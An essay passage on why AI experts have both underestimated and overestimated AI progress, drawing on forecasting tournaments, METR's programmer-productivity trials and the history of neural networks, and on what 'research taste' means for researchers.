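A wrong forecast from someone this eminent can do harm. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. The US now has a shortage of radiologists.

The radiologist Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One (2026) that AI in healthcare is like the early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as a normal car. He thinks AI in healthcare is much closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026.

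People working on driverless cars were also too optimistic. Sergey Brin said in 2012 that the public would be able to use Google's within five years. Chris Urmson, the roboticist who led the project, said in 2015 that his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he was old enough for one in four and a half years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Urmson was describing a goal and Musk was selling cars, so neither statement is a fully reliable guide to what the speaker expected, but all three dates passed without anything close to what they had described. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

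Driverless cars arrived later than predicted. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove, so the business still needs to improve. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that driverless taxis would never work would have been at least as wrong as Brin.

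These examples were selected with hindsight as much as the quotations from sceptics were, so a fairer picture needs forecasts collected before the results were known.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a forecasting tournament about AI on the website Metaculus. It had 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the site's combined forecasts, which drew on 25 to 100 people per question.

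Each forecast was a range of possible values with a probability attached to each part of it. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should fall in the upper half of their ranges about as often as in the lower half. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions together. But when he divided them into four groups, a pattern appeared:

| Type of question | Example | Forecasters expected |
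|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on image and text tests | Too little |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too much |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much |

The result for economics was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the total, so the total alone would have made the forecasters look unbiased.

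Prieto suggests the obvious interpretation, that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but he also gives reasons to doubt it. Most of the fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the very fastest don't have graphics processors, the chips that developers normally use to train AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how quickly a field is growing. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so we can learn little from the results about what happened next.

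I think the economic questions are a poor measure too. The market value of technology companies depends on interest rates and investors' moods as well as on AI, so someone could have predicted every AI product of 2022 correctly and still been wrong about that year's share prices.

The tournament is therefore decent evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but weak evidence that they overestimated AI's practical effects. The forecasters were also overconfident. When progress was slower than the middle of their range, the true value should have fallen in the bottom tenth of the range about one time in five, but it did so more than half the time. The forecasters were Metaculus users, who aren't a sample of leading machine-learning researchers.

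### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR's 2025 trial is better evidence on both counts, because machine-learning experts forecast its result and it measured how useful AI was in real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and contribute to). The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

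The experiment worked like this:

1. Each programmer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. There were 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.
3. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent, including time on corrections after another programmer had reviewed the work.

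When the developers were allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. The researchers also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions. The machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities, so they are fairly similar to the leading researchers this report is about.

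Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. This is how long people thought it would take with AI, and how long it really took:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers 19% slower. The exact figure is uncertain because only 16 people took part, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and even a 2% slowdown is far from what the experts expected. The programmers themselves still misjudged how AI had affected their speed after they had finished the work.

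Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked information about the unwritten rules contributors were supposed to follow. The AI was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth was overoptimism itself, since people who think AI is saving them time keep using it when it isn't. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on smaller or less familiar projects.

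The result is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer considered the new data reliable. The returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

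Some programmers refused to take part in the experiment because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR (2026) thinks that its estimates of how much AI helps are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part.

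*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Its method can't estimate the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted, so it recovered only part of what was missing.

Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The two estimates can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard that a project doesn't need. METR had good reason to be suspicious of such estimates after its first trial, and its own staff gave the lowest ones of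 any group. A few respondents reported gains of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

The newest experiment avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those who worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so it didn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. But the result makes it hard to believe that a trial with today's models would still find a slowdown.

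The machine-learning experts were badly wrong about early 2025, but they may have been off by only a year or two. If programmers like these now finish their work 38% sooner with AI, the experts expected too much too soon, as did the people who promised driverless cars, but by a much smaller margin.

### Scores and practical effects

Researchers may underestimate how well AI will do on well-defined tests and overestimate how quickly it will change the world outside them. Doing well on such tests is different from doing real work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities.

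The METR trial suggests one way this can happen. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write code that did the main thing a task required, but that it left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such code might pass every automatic test of whether it works, but the people in charge of the project would send it back.

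As a rule about forecasts, though, the idea has exceptions in both directions:

| | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined tasks** | MATH and MMLU (forecasts from 2021 and 2022), Cybench (2025) | World chess champion by 1967, SWE-bench Verified (2025) |
| **Use in the world** | ChatGPT's first users (2022), AI companies' revenue (2025) | Radiologists (2016), driverless cars (2012 to 2019), programmers' speed (2025) |

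Few tasks are better defined than winning at chess, but Simon's forecast for it was 30 years too early. The rule might hold only for recent systems, but then it describes just the period since about 2020.

ChatGPT is the clearest exception on the practical side, because some of the people who knew the model best underestimated demand for it. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a "research preview". *The Atlantic* later reported that staff had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days, at least ten times as many as anyone in the pool had guessed.

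Chatbots may have spread faster than robotaxis because they are useful long before they are reliable. Someone who gets a bad answer can ignore it and try again, and nobody needs a regulator's permission to use a chatbot. A driverless taxi has to handle almost everything that can happen on a road before it can carry its first passenger without a human driver. So perhaps people overestimate AI mainly when it has to do a whole job to a high standard before anyone benefits. This explanation fits the cases better, but I chose it to fit them, so it would need testing on forecasts that nobody has scored yet.

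A better test of the original rule is to ask the same people about both benchmark scores and practical effects. The Metaculus tournament did this, and its results roughly supported the rule. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 also did this, but its results mostly went against the rule. Its forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, a practical measure, by far more than they underestimated benchmark scores. But they overestimated public concern about AI, so their errors on practical questions weren't all in the same direction.

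The claim that researchers "systematically" underestimate AI therefore needs to specify what they underestimate and when. It holds up reasonably well for scores on tests of language and mathematics since about 2020, but it is false for the computer scientists of 1972 and doesn't describe what experts have expected from AI at work. A pessimistic temperament doesn't explain the errors either. Hinton expected too much of neural networks in radiology and, by his own account, too little of them in general. If machine-learning experts had a general habit of playing AI down, those in METR's trial should have predicted too small a benefit, but they predicted a large one that did not occur.

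## Why might people who build these systems misjudge them?

Any explanation of these errors has to account for both underestimates and overestimates. Since about 2020, some experts have expected too little of AI on tests of language and mathematics, while others, and sometimes the same ones, have expected too much of it in hospitals and software projects. Some proposed explanations are about how researchers reason, and others are about what they stand to gain or lose.

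### Seeing only the mechanism

Hans Moravec thought that building a machine could make its abilities harder to appreciate. In a 1998 article hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had 256 special chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Its builders, he wrote, claimed no intelligence for it, only speed, some tuning by chess experts and a large store of openings and endings. Kasparov saw an "alien intelligence" in its play and worried that people were secretly feeding it ideas. Moravec thought the builders saw less in it because they knew every part of the machine but didn't play chess well enough to see how good the result was.

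In the same way, someone who knows that an LLM multiplies long lists of numbers to predict the next token may dismiss it as "just" statistics. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that any intelligence people manage to build will be made of steps that aren't themselves intelligent. We therefore can't judge what a model can do from the fact that it is made of such steps.

But Moravec was explaining why engineers wouldn't say their machines had minds. Failing to predict what a machine will do is a different mistake, and Deep Blue's builders presumably thought it could beat Kasparov. They may also have understood its limits better than Kasparov did. In 1989 he had said it was impossible for a computer to beat the world champion, because a computer that could do that would also be able to write the best plays, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

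In the surveys, people who knew more about how AI works underestimated it less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that knowledge caused the underestimation. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the results AI went on to achieve, and the experts on the LEAP panel expected higher scores on FrontierMath than the public did. The people who bet most heavily on language models were also building them. Moravec's idea may explain why some researchers say a model doesn't understand anything, but it explains very little about their forecasts.

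### Taking present flaws for permanent limits

A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering concluded that "with our present devices" they had no hope of racing trains or cars (Clarke 1962, *Hazards of Prophecy*). The power an aeroplane needs grows with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour, 2.5 times the speed, takes about 15.6 times the power, or roughly 470 horsepower. The calculation was fine for the aeroplanes of the day, but engineers built better ones, and by the time Pickering died in 1938, some flew at 400 miles an hour.

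In March 2025, Carlini listed four supposed limits on language models and noted that models had already partly broken three of them. He compares the search for such limits to asking whether we could reach the Moon by building taller towers. Known physical laws rule that out, but nobody has found a similar law for LLMs. He also noticed that when models passed one supposed limit, people tended to propose another. Six months before he wrote, they had been saying that LLMs would never get much better than GPT-4, and they proposed a new limit after reasoning models came out.

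The evidence for this explanation includes reasons that LEAP's panellists gave before they knew whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, as well as quotations picked out afterwards. Several of the sceptics pointed to the models' low scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, using a weakness from 2025 to predict what would happen by 2030. The explanation also fits how much worse long-range forecasts have been than forecasts for the next year. Most of today's flaws will still exist in six months, so assuming they are permanent does little harm to a short forecast.

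But some flaws last. LLMs still don't learn continually from their work, and driverless cars struggled with unusual situations for years after their makers expected to have solved the problem. A forecaster who assumed every flaw would soon disappear would have made Sergey Brin's mistake about cars. Carlini's advice to choose a line in advance helps people notice when they were wrong, but it doesn't help them predict which flaws will last.

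Experience with small models can mislead people in a similar way. In most fields, a method that fails on an easy problem will also fail on a hard one, so it normally makes sense to test a small version first. Gwern Branwen argues that neural networks often break this rule. One of his examples is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Systems that trained on a few hundred levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others. Systems that trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen. A researcher who stopped at a few hundred could reasonably have concluded that the method could only memorise.

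If this explanation is right, people who worked closely with small models should have been wrong about the abilities of larger ones. Carlini and nostalgebraist both fit this pattern, but two people are a small sample. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues also worked with small models, and used them to forecast GPT-3's loss well. Small models seem to have been a good guide to a larger model's loss but a poor guide to its abilities.

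### Tests that missed what had changed

Many of the standard language tests of 2020 asked for a single right answer. In LAMBADA, for example, a model supplies the last word of a passage, and in WinoGrande it chooses which of two words fits a blank. Neither test can show whether a model writes good parodies. Branwen thinks GPT-3 also scored lower than it should have because the prompts were badly written and because the model divided text into tokens in a way that made arithmetic especially hard.

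On this view, people who used GPT-3 should have been more impressed than people who only read its scores. Interest did grow after OpenAI gave outsiders access, which it hadn't yet done when people dismissed the paper in May 2020. But hands-on experience with language models didn't convince nostalgebraist or Carlini. Branwen doesn't say how many critics had tried GPT-3, so this explanation depends largely on his own account of his opponents.

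This explanation also works less well for recent years. There is now an "evaluation gap" between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, so someone who relies on benchmarks may expect too much of the models.

### Careers and reputations

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They then compared what happened in those scientists' specialities with what happened in similar ones whose stars were still alive:

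- Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%.
- Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%.
- Among these outsiders' papers, the number that became some of the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise at all.

The growth came mostly from papers that didn't build on the star's work. This is good evidence that eminent researchers can affect what others choose to study. If a field's leading figures prefer other methods, newcomers may be reluctant to try scaling.

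The study by Azoulay and colleagues is much weaker evidence about what eminent people believe. They note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, and the stars don't seem to have used their influence over grants or journals to keep them out. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields that are organised differently. Machine learning certainly is, since OpenAI, for example, didn't need a senior professor's approval to spend millions of dollars on GPT-3.

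Several prominent sceptics favour methods they have spent years on. Yann LeCun wants machines to learn from video, and Richard Sutton wants them to learn from experience. But their opinions may have shaped their careers, since people usually choose to work on what they think will succeed. At 75, Geoffrey Hinton gave up a belief he had held for decades. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers' seniority didn't predict when they expected human-level AI. It probably would have if long careers made researchers stubborn.

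Branwen suspects that researchers are also protecting their reputations, since a cautious mistake does less damage than a bold one. He describes people who speak in a calm "voice of authority", never give a number and never have to apologise. His example is "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the atomic bomb, published when Britain had already begun working on one.

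One of Clarke's stories is better evidence, because it includes what happened to the expert afterwards. In 1956 Richard Woolley, the new Astronomer Royal, told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched the first satellite the next year. Newspapers teased him about the remark, but he still became a leading member of the committee that advised the British government on space research.

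Bold mistakes often do just as little harm to a researcher's reputation. Hinton won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize after predicting the end of radiology. Perhaps reputations don't depend much on accuracy in either direction. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) recounts a story in which the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young wartime statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

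Rewarding people for accuracy is one way to test whether a wish to sound respectable distorts their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives to be accurate and still expected too little of AI. METR also paid experts for accurate forecasts of its programming trial, and they expected too much of AI. A wish to sound respectable may affect what researchers say in interviews, but it can't explain most of the errors in the surveys and tournaments.

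### Would extending a line have worked better?

Perhaps experts do badly because they think too hard about why a trend should stop. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long study, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), compared experts with well-informed laypeople and simple rules. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as elections, wars and inflation. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. A doctorate or a professorship gave experts almost no advantage over an attentive reader of good newspapers.

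How people thought did affect their accuracy. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an ancient line about the hedgehog that knows one big thing. They applied a single idea to everything and were more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. The foxes, who drew on many ideas and often introduced counterpoints with "however", were more accurate.

The term "hedgehog", meaning someone with one big idea, fits the believers in scaling, whose idea happened to work, better than it fits the LLM sceptics. The sceptics also predicted too little change, whereas hedgehogs predicted too much, according to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*.

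The study also has limits. *Forecasting Tournaments* points out that Tetlock didn't design it to encourage people's best performance. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins notes the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that its questions were unusually hard. Political experts may also differ from engineers, who can run experiments on what they are predicting.

The 2022 tournament is more relevant. Individual forecasters in it were no more accurate than an extrapolation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. The median may have been more accurate than assuming nothing would change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

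The comparison covers all 38 questions, only a few of which were about AI, so it doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI results. For some of the biggest surprises, there was hardly a trend to extend. MATH was only a few months old when Jacob Steinhardt published his contestants' forecasts for it in August 2021. Where there was a trend, extending it sometimes led to errors. Forecasters who expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep rising quickly in 2025 were too optimistic. OpenAI didn't publish its pretraining losses until November 2026, but an employee who had extended their slow decline from 2022 to 2025 would have missed the much faster fall that METR found in the 2026 figures.

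Carlini gives a more extreme example. In 1958, NASA received 0.1% of the American federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in another four, reaching about 4%. Seven more years at that rate would have taken it to 160% of the budget. Instead, it fell by half within five years, and astronauts stopped walking on the Moon in 1972. Midway through this growth, Clarke advised would-be prophets to follow "all technical extrapolations to their logical conclusion".

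Even so, it is a good habit to assume a trend will continue unless there is a specific reason to think it won't. Carlini wondered whether he could still demand proof from the believers after they had shown a trend across six orders of magnitude and predicted it would hold for three more. He thought it might be his job to explain why the trend would stop.

### Was the doubt reasonable at the time?

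Clarke divided failed prophets into two groups. In a failure of nerve, someone has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that practical flying machines were impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, someone reasons correctly from the known facts, but the most important fact is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever know what the stars were made of. Scientists later found out with the spectroscope, which separates starlight into colours. Clarke thought this second mistake was less blameworthy because nobody could have imagined the spectroscope.

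Before about 2018, doubt about language models was at worst a failure of imagination. Earlier attempts to build general AI had produced many disappointments, including machine translation in the 1950s and the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed hand-written rules. Even Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that human performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever". Branwen was highly sceptical of scaling when he became interested in AI in 2004. He says nobody at the time had a general algorithm that would improve with more computing power alone.

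Moravec later argued that those disappointments meant less than they seemed to. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers mostly kept using machines that ran about a million instructions a second. Their experiments therefore couldn't show how their methods would perform with more power. That was a good reason to be less confident that AI would fail, but not a reason to expect any particular method to succeed.

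By early 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues had published their scaling curves. Someone who read them and refused to believe that the loss would keep falling arguably showed a failure of nerve. But nobody had a formula for predicting which abilities a lower loss would bring, so it was still reasonable to doubt that a better predictor would be able to reason.

Researchers can also have a good technical argument but misjudge what others will pay for. According to the physicist Edward Teller, Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later visited Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked, he told Teller, "You have done just that." Researchers who thought giant language models would cost too much made a similar mistake.

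Clarke chose his examples in hindsight. He collected experts who wrongly called something impossible, and had no reason to collect the ones who were right. He could also expect progress too soon. In a magazine article from about 1970, he predicted ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001.

People can underestimate a technology through bad luck rather than bad judgement. Suppose that in 2018 someone looks at five earlier routes to general AI, all of which failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts. This gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. If this person gives scaling a 14% chance and it then works, they haven't made an obvious mistake.

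Now suppose GPT-3 comes out and its loss falls where the curve predicted. The person thinks this result is three times as likely if scaling is a route to general AI as if it is another dead end. The odds in favour go from 1:6 to 3:6, and the probability rises from 14% to 33%. Another equally strong result would raise it to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could reasonably doubt scaling in 2018 and still doubt it in 2020, but be wrong to doubt it as strongly after several more successes.

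By this standard, Carlini's early scepticism was reasonable, but staying just as sceptical through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM is harder to defend. LeCun's claim about the object on the table was a mistake of judgement as well as a wrong prediction, because he said "never", which implies a probability of 0% that no evidence could raise.

### Which explanations hold up?

The table ranks the explanations from best to worst supported.

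| Explanation | Support | Does it apply to forecasts made today? |
|---|---|---|
| People take present flaws for permanent limits | Fairly strong. Forecasters gave such reasons before they knew the result | Yes, especially to arguments from poor reliability or the lack of continual learning |
| People neglect trends | Moderate. Simple rules did well in two large studies, but mostly on other subjects | Yes, though it is often unclear which trend to extend |
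| Small models mislead | Moderate. It has a clear mechanism but few documented cases | Yes, because most forecasters haven't used the next generation of models |
| Standard tests missed new abilities | Moderate for GPT-3, weak in general | Partly, but today's tests may also make models look too useful |
| Caution protects reputations | Weak. Errors remained when people had a reason to be accurate | Mostly to public statements |
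| Careers depend on rival methods | Weak. The best evidence comes from biology and concerns what people study | Yes, but many careers now depend on LLMs |
| Knowing the mechanism hides the result | Very weak for forecasts | Mainly to arguments about whether models understand |

Anyone can make the top three mistakes, including superforecasters and bloggers, which fits the evidence that leading researchers weren't unusually bad at judging these systems. None of the seven explains why experts expected too much of AI in hospitals and on the roads. The more likely cause there is that they knew the technology much better than the jobs.

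Incentives have also changed since 2018, when researchers who dismissed language models usually had only an opinion at stake. Many of the people who know the models best now have salaries and shares that depend on them, which gives them a reason to overestimate the models. Their habits of reasoning may still lead them to underestimate the models, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

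## What is research taste, and does it include foresight about the field?

Anybody could make most of the mistakes behind the missed forecasts. Whether these mistakes also count against a researcher's taste depends on what "taste" means, and researchers use the word in different ways.

Chris Olah, known for studying how neural networks work internally, defines taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Jason Wei, another machine-learning researcher, defines it almost the same way in *Practicing AI research*. He divides research into four skills and uses "taste" only for coming up with ideas and choosing among them. The other three are running experiments, writing papers and increasing their impact.

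Neel Nanda, who works in the same branch of the field as Olah, defines taste much more broadly, to include every research decision that has no obvious right answer. Examples are whether an odd result is worth a week's work, whether an experiment will rule out the rival explanation, and which finding the paper should be about. He thinks talent helps, but that people mostly learn taste from experience, as a neural network learns from data.

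None of these definitions includes predicting where the field will go. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, came closer to including it. He used the word "style" to mean working on the right problem, at the right time and in the right way. In *You and Your Research* (1986), he said that for some years he spent Friday afternoons, about 10% of his time, thinking only about large questions, such as where computing was heading and how it would change science.

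He justified the time by comparing it to a drunken sailor's walk. If each of the sailor's steps goes in a random direction, his expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps take him about 100 steps away. Someone who gives up a tenth of those steps to work out the direction, then walks in a straight line, gets 9,000 steps away, which is 90 times as far.

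The arithmetic works for any fixed direction, including a wrong one. Hamming seems to have accepted this, because he also told students that having an accurate vision mattered less than they might think, and that getting anywhere was better than drifting. So he wanted researchers to have a view of the future, but didn't insist that it be correct.

Even the narrow definition of research taste includes some foresight. Hamming pointed out that a problem is important partly because somebody has a possible way to attack it. Time travel would be a major discovery, but hardly anyone works on it because they have so few clues about how to start. Choosing a problem therefore requires judging what methods can do, and choosing a long project requires predicting what they will be able to do by the end. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2019 on special-purpose software for summarising documents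 was assuming, perhaps without realising it, that general language models wouldn't be good at summarising by 2024.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both AlexNet and GPT-3, has an account of taste that depends even more on foresight. He told Patel in November 2025 that he looks for beauty, simplicity and "correct inspiration from the brain". For example, he thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter but its neurons do, because there are so many of them, so AI should use artificial neurons. When enough of these considerations agree, he forms what he calls a top-down belief that something like this has to work, which keeps him going when experiments go badly.

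Sutskever's standard is hard to use as a test, because other people apply it and get different answers. Yann LeCun also reasons from how people learn but bets on video, and Geoffrey Hinton came to doubt that networks need to become more like brains. The standard also requires the inspiration to be "correct", and often nobody can tell which inspiration was correct until the method has succeeded or failed.

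### Four abilities, learned at different speeds

The online post *TastyBench* divides taste into a strategic part (which mountain to climb) and a tactical part (how to climb it). For judging missed forecasts, it helps to divide it further:

| Ability | A typical question | Usual wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Is this worth six months? | Months to years |
| Designing experiments | Will this tell the two explanations apart? | Hours to weeks |
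| Interpreting results | Did the method fail, or is there a bug? | Days to months |
| Research imagination | What could this method do with 1,000 times more computing power? | Years to decades |

Experimental taste is the ability to design experiments and interpret their results, which a researcher needs once the problem is chosen. Research imagination is the ability to see what a method could become, far beyond its present results.

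The abilities overlap, since someone who understands why a small network behaves as it does may also have a better idea of what a big one would do. In an earlier interview, in March 2023, Sutskever told Patel that most of his work is understanding results and that having new ideas is a modest part of it. He described the work on AlexNet as "a new understanding of very old things".

The waiting times greatly affect how well people can learn. Over a 30-year career, a researcher who runs one informative experiment a week gets about 1,500 lessons in experiment design. Olah says it often takes months to test a research idea properly, so people get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their choice of problems. Three a year would make 90 over those 30 years. A big question about what a method could become may take 20 years to settle, and few people see more than a handful of those settled.

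With so little feedback, neither the researcher nor anyone else can easily tell skill from luck. Someone who answered ten such questions, which is a generous number, by tossing a coin would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. In a field with hundreds of prominent researchers, dozens could have an impressive record by chance.

Olah suggests ways to get feedback with less effort, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watching what happens when other people try an idea you had. This should work fairly well for choosing problems, because a good mentor has seen many projects succeed and fail. It works less well for research imagination, because the mentor has also seen only a few methods rise or fall, and may have learned the same opinion as you from the same colleagues. Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions long before the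 intuitions are correct. Where feedback takes decades, they may stay overconfident for their whole career.

### From *Perceptrons* to AlexNet

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network that could learn to classify simple patterns. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what such machines couldn't do.

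In the best-known example, a unit has two inputs, each of which is on or off, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. The task is to fire when exactly one input is on.

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* can't be below 0.
2. Each input must make the unit fire by itself, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both greater than *t*.
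3. With both inputs on, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit fires when it should stay silent.

No choice of weights avoids this, but a network with a middle layer can do the task easily. One middle unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the output fires if the first does and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody at the time had a good way to train the middle layer. They also made what they called an intuitive judgement that extending the theory of simple perceptrons to more complicated ones would be "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

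Minsky and Papert's intuition was wrong, although their proofs were right. Minsky didn't lack experience, since he had built a neural-network machine as a graduate student in 1951. His 1967 forecast shows that he was too optimistic about AI as a whole, yet he underestimated a method that he and his colleagues weren't using.

Research on neural networks shrank in the 1970s. People often blame the book, though funding and researchers had already begun moving to programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train middle layers to find useful features. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Others had invented versions of the method earlier, but these had little effect on the field.

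LeCun, who joined Bell Labs in 1988, used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, which move the same small pattern detector across a whole image, so they have to learn what an edge or a loop looks like only once. His networks could read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s a commercial system using them was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States.

Even so, most of the field spent the next decade preferring other methods, which had a clearer mathematical theory and did about as well on the small datasets then available. In 2012, AlexNet won a contest to name the objects in photographs. It was a convolutional network with about 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Each entrant had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entrant.

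Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental advance in deep learning was the discovery that a big neural network trained with backpropagation could do a lot of things. Neural networks and backpropagation weren't new, but "for the longest time" people didn't see what they could do together. Researchers with only experimental taste might never have discovered this, because a careful experimenter in 1995 would have found, correctly, that neural networks were often no better than the alternatives. Believing in them required some idea of what they would do with data and computers that didn't exist yet.

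Hinton and LeCun may have had exceptional research imagination, but their success alone doesn't show it, because we remember the people who persisted with neural networks far better than those who persisted with something that never worked. In a discussion that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work began with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias. Someone who ignored their mentors and produced nothing is unlikely to have joined the discussion.

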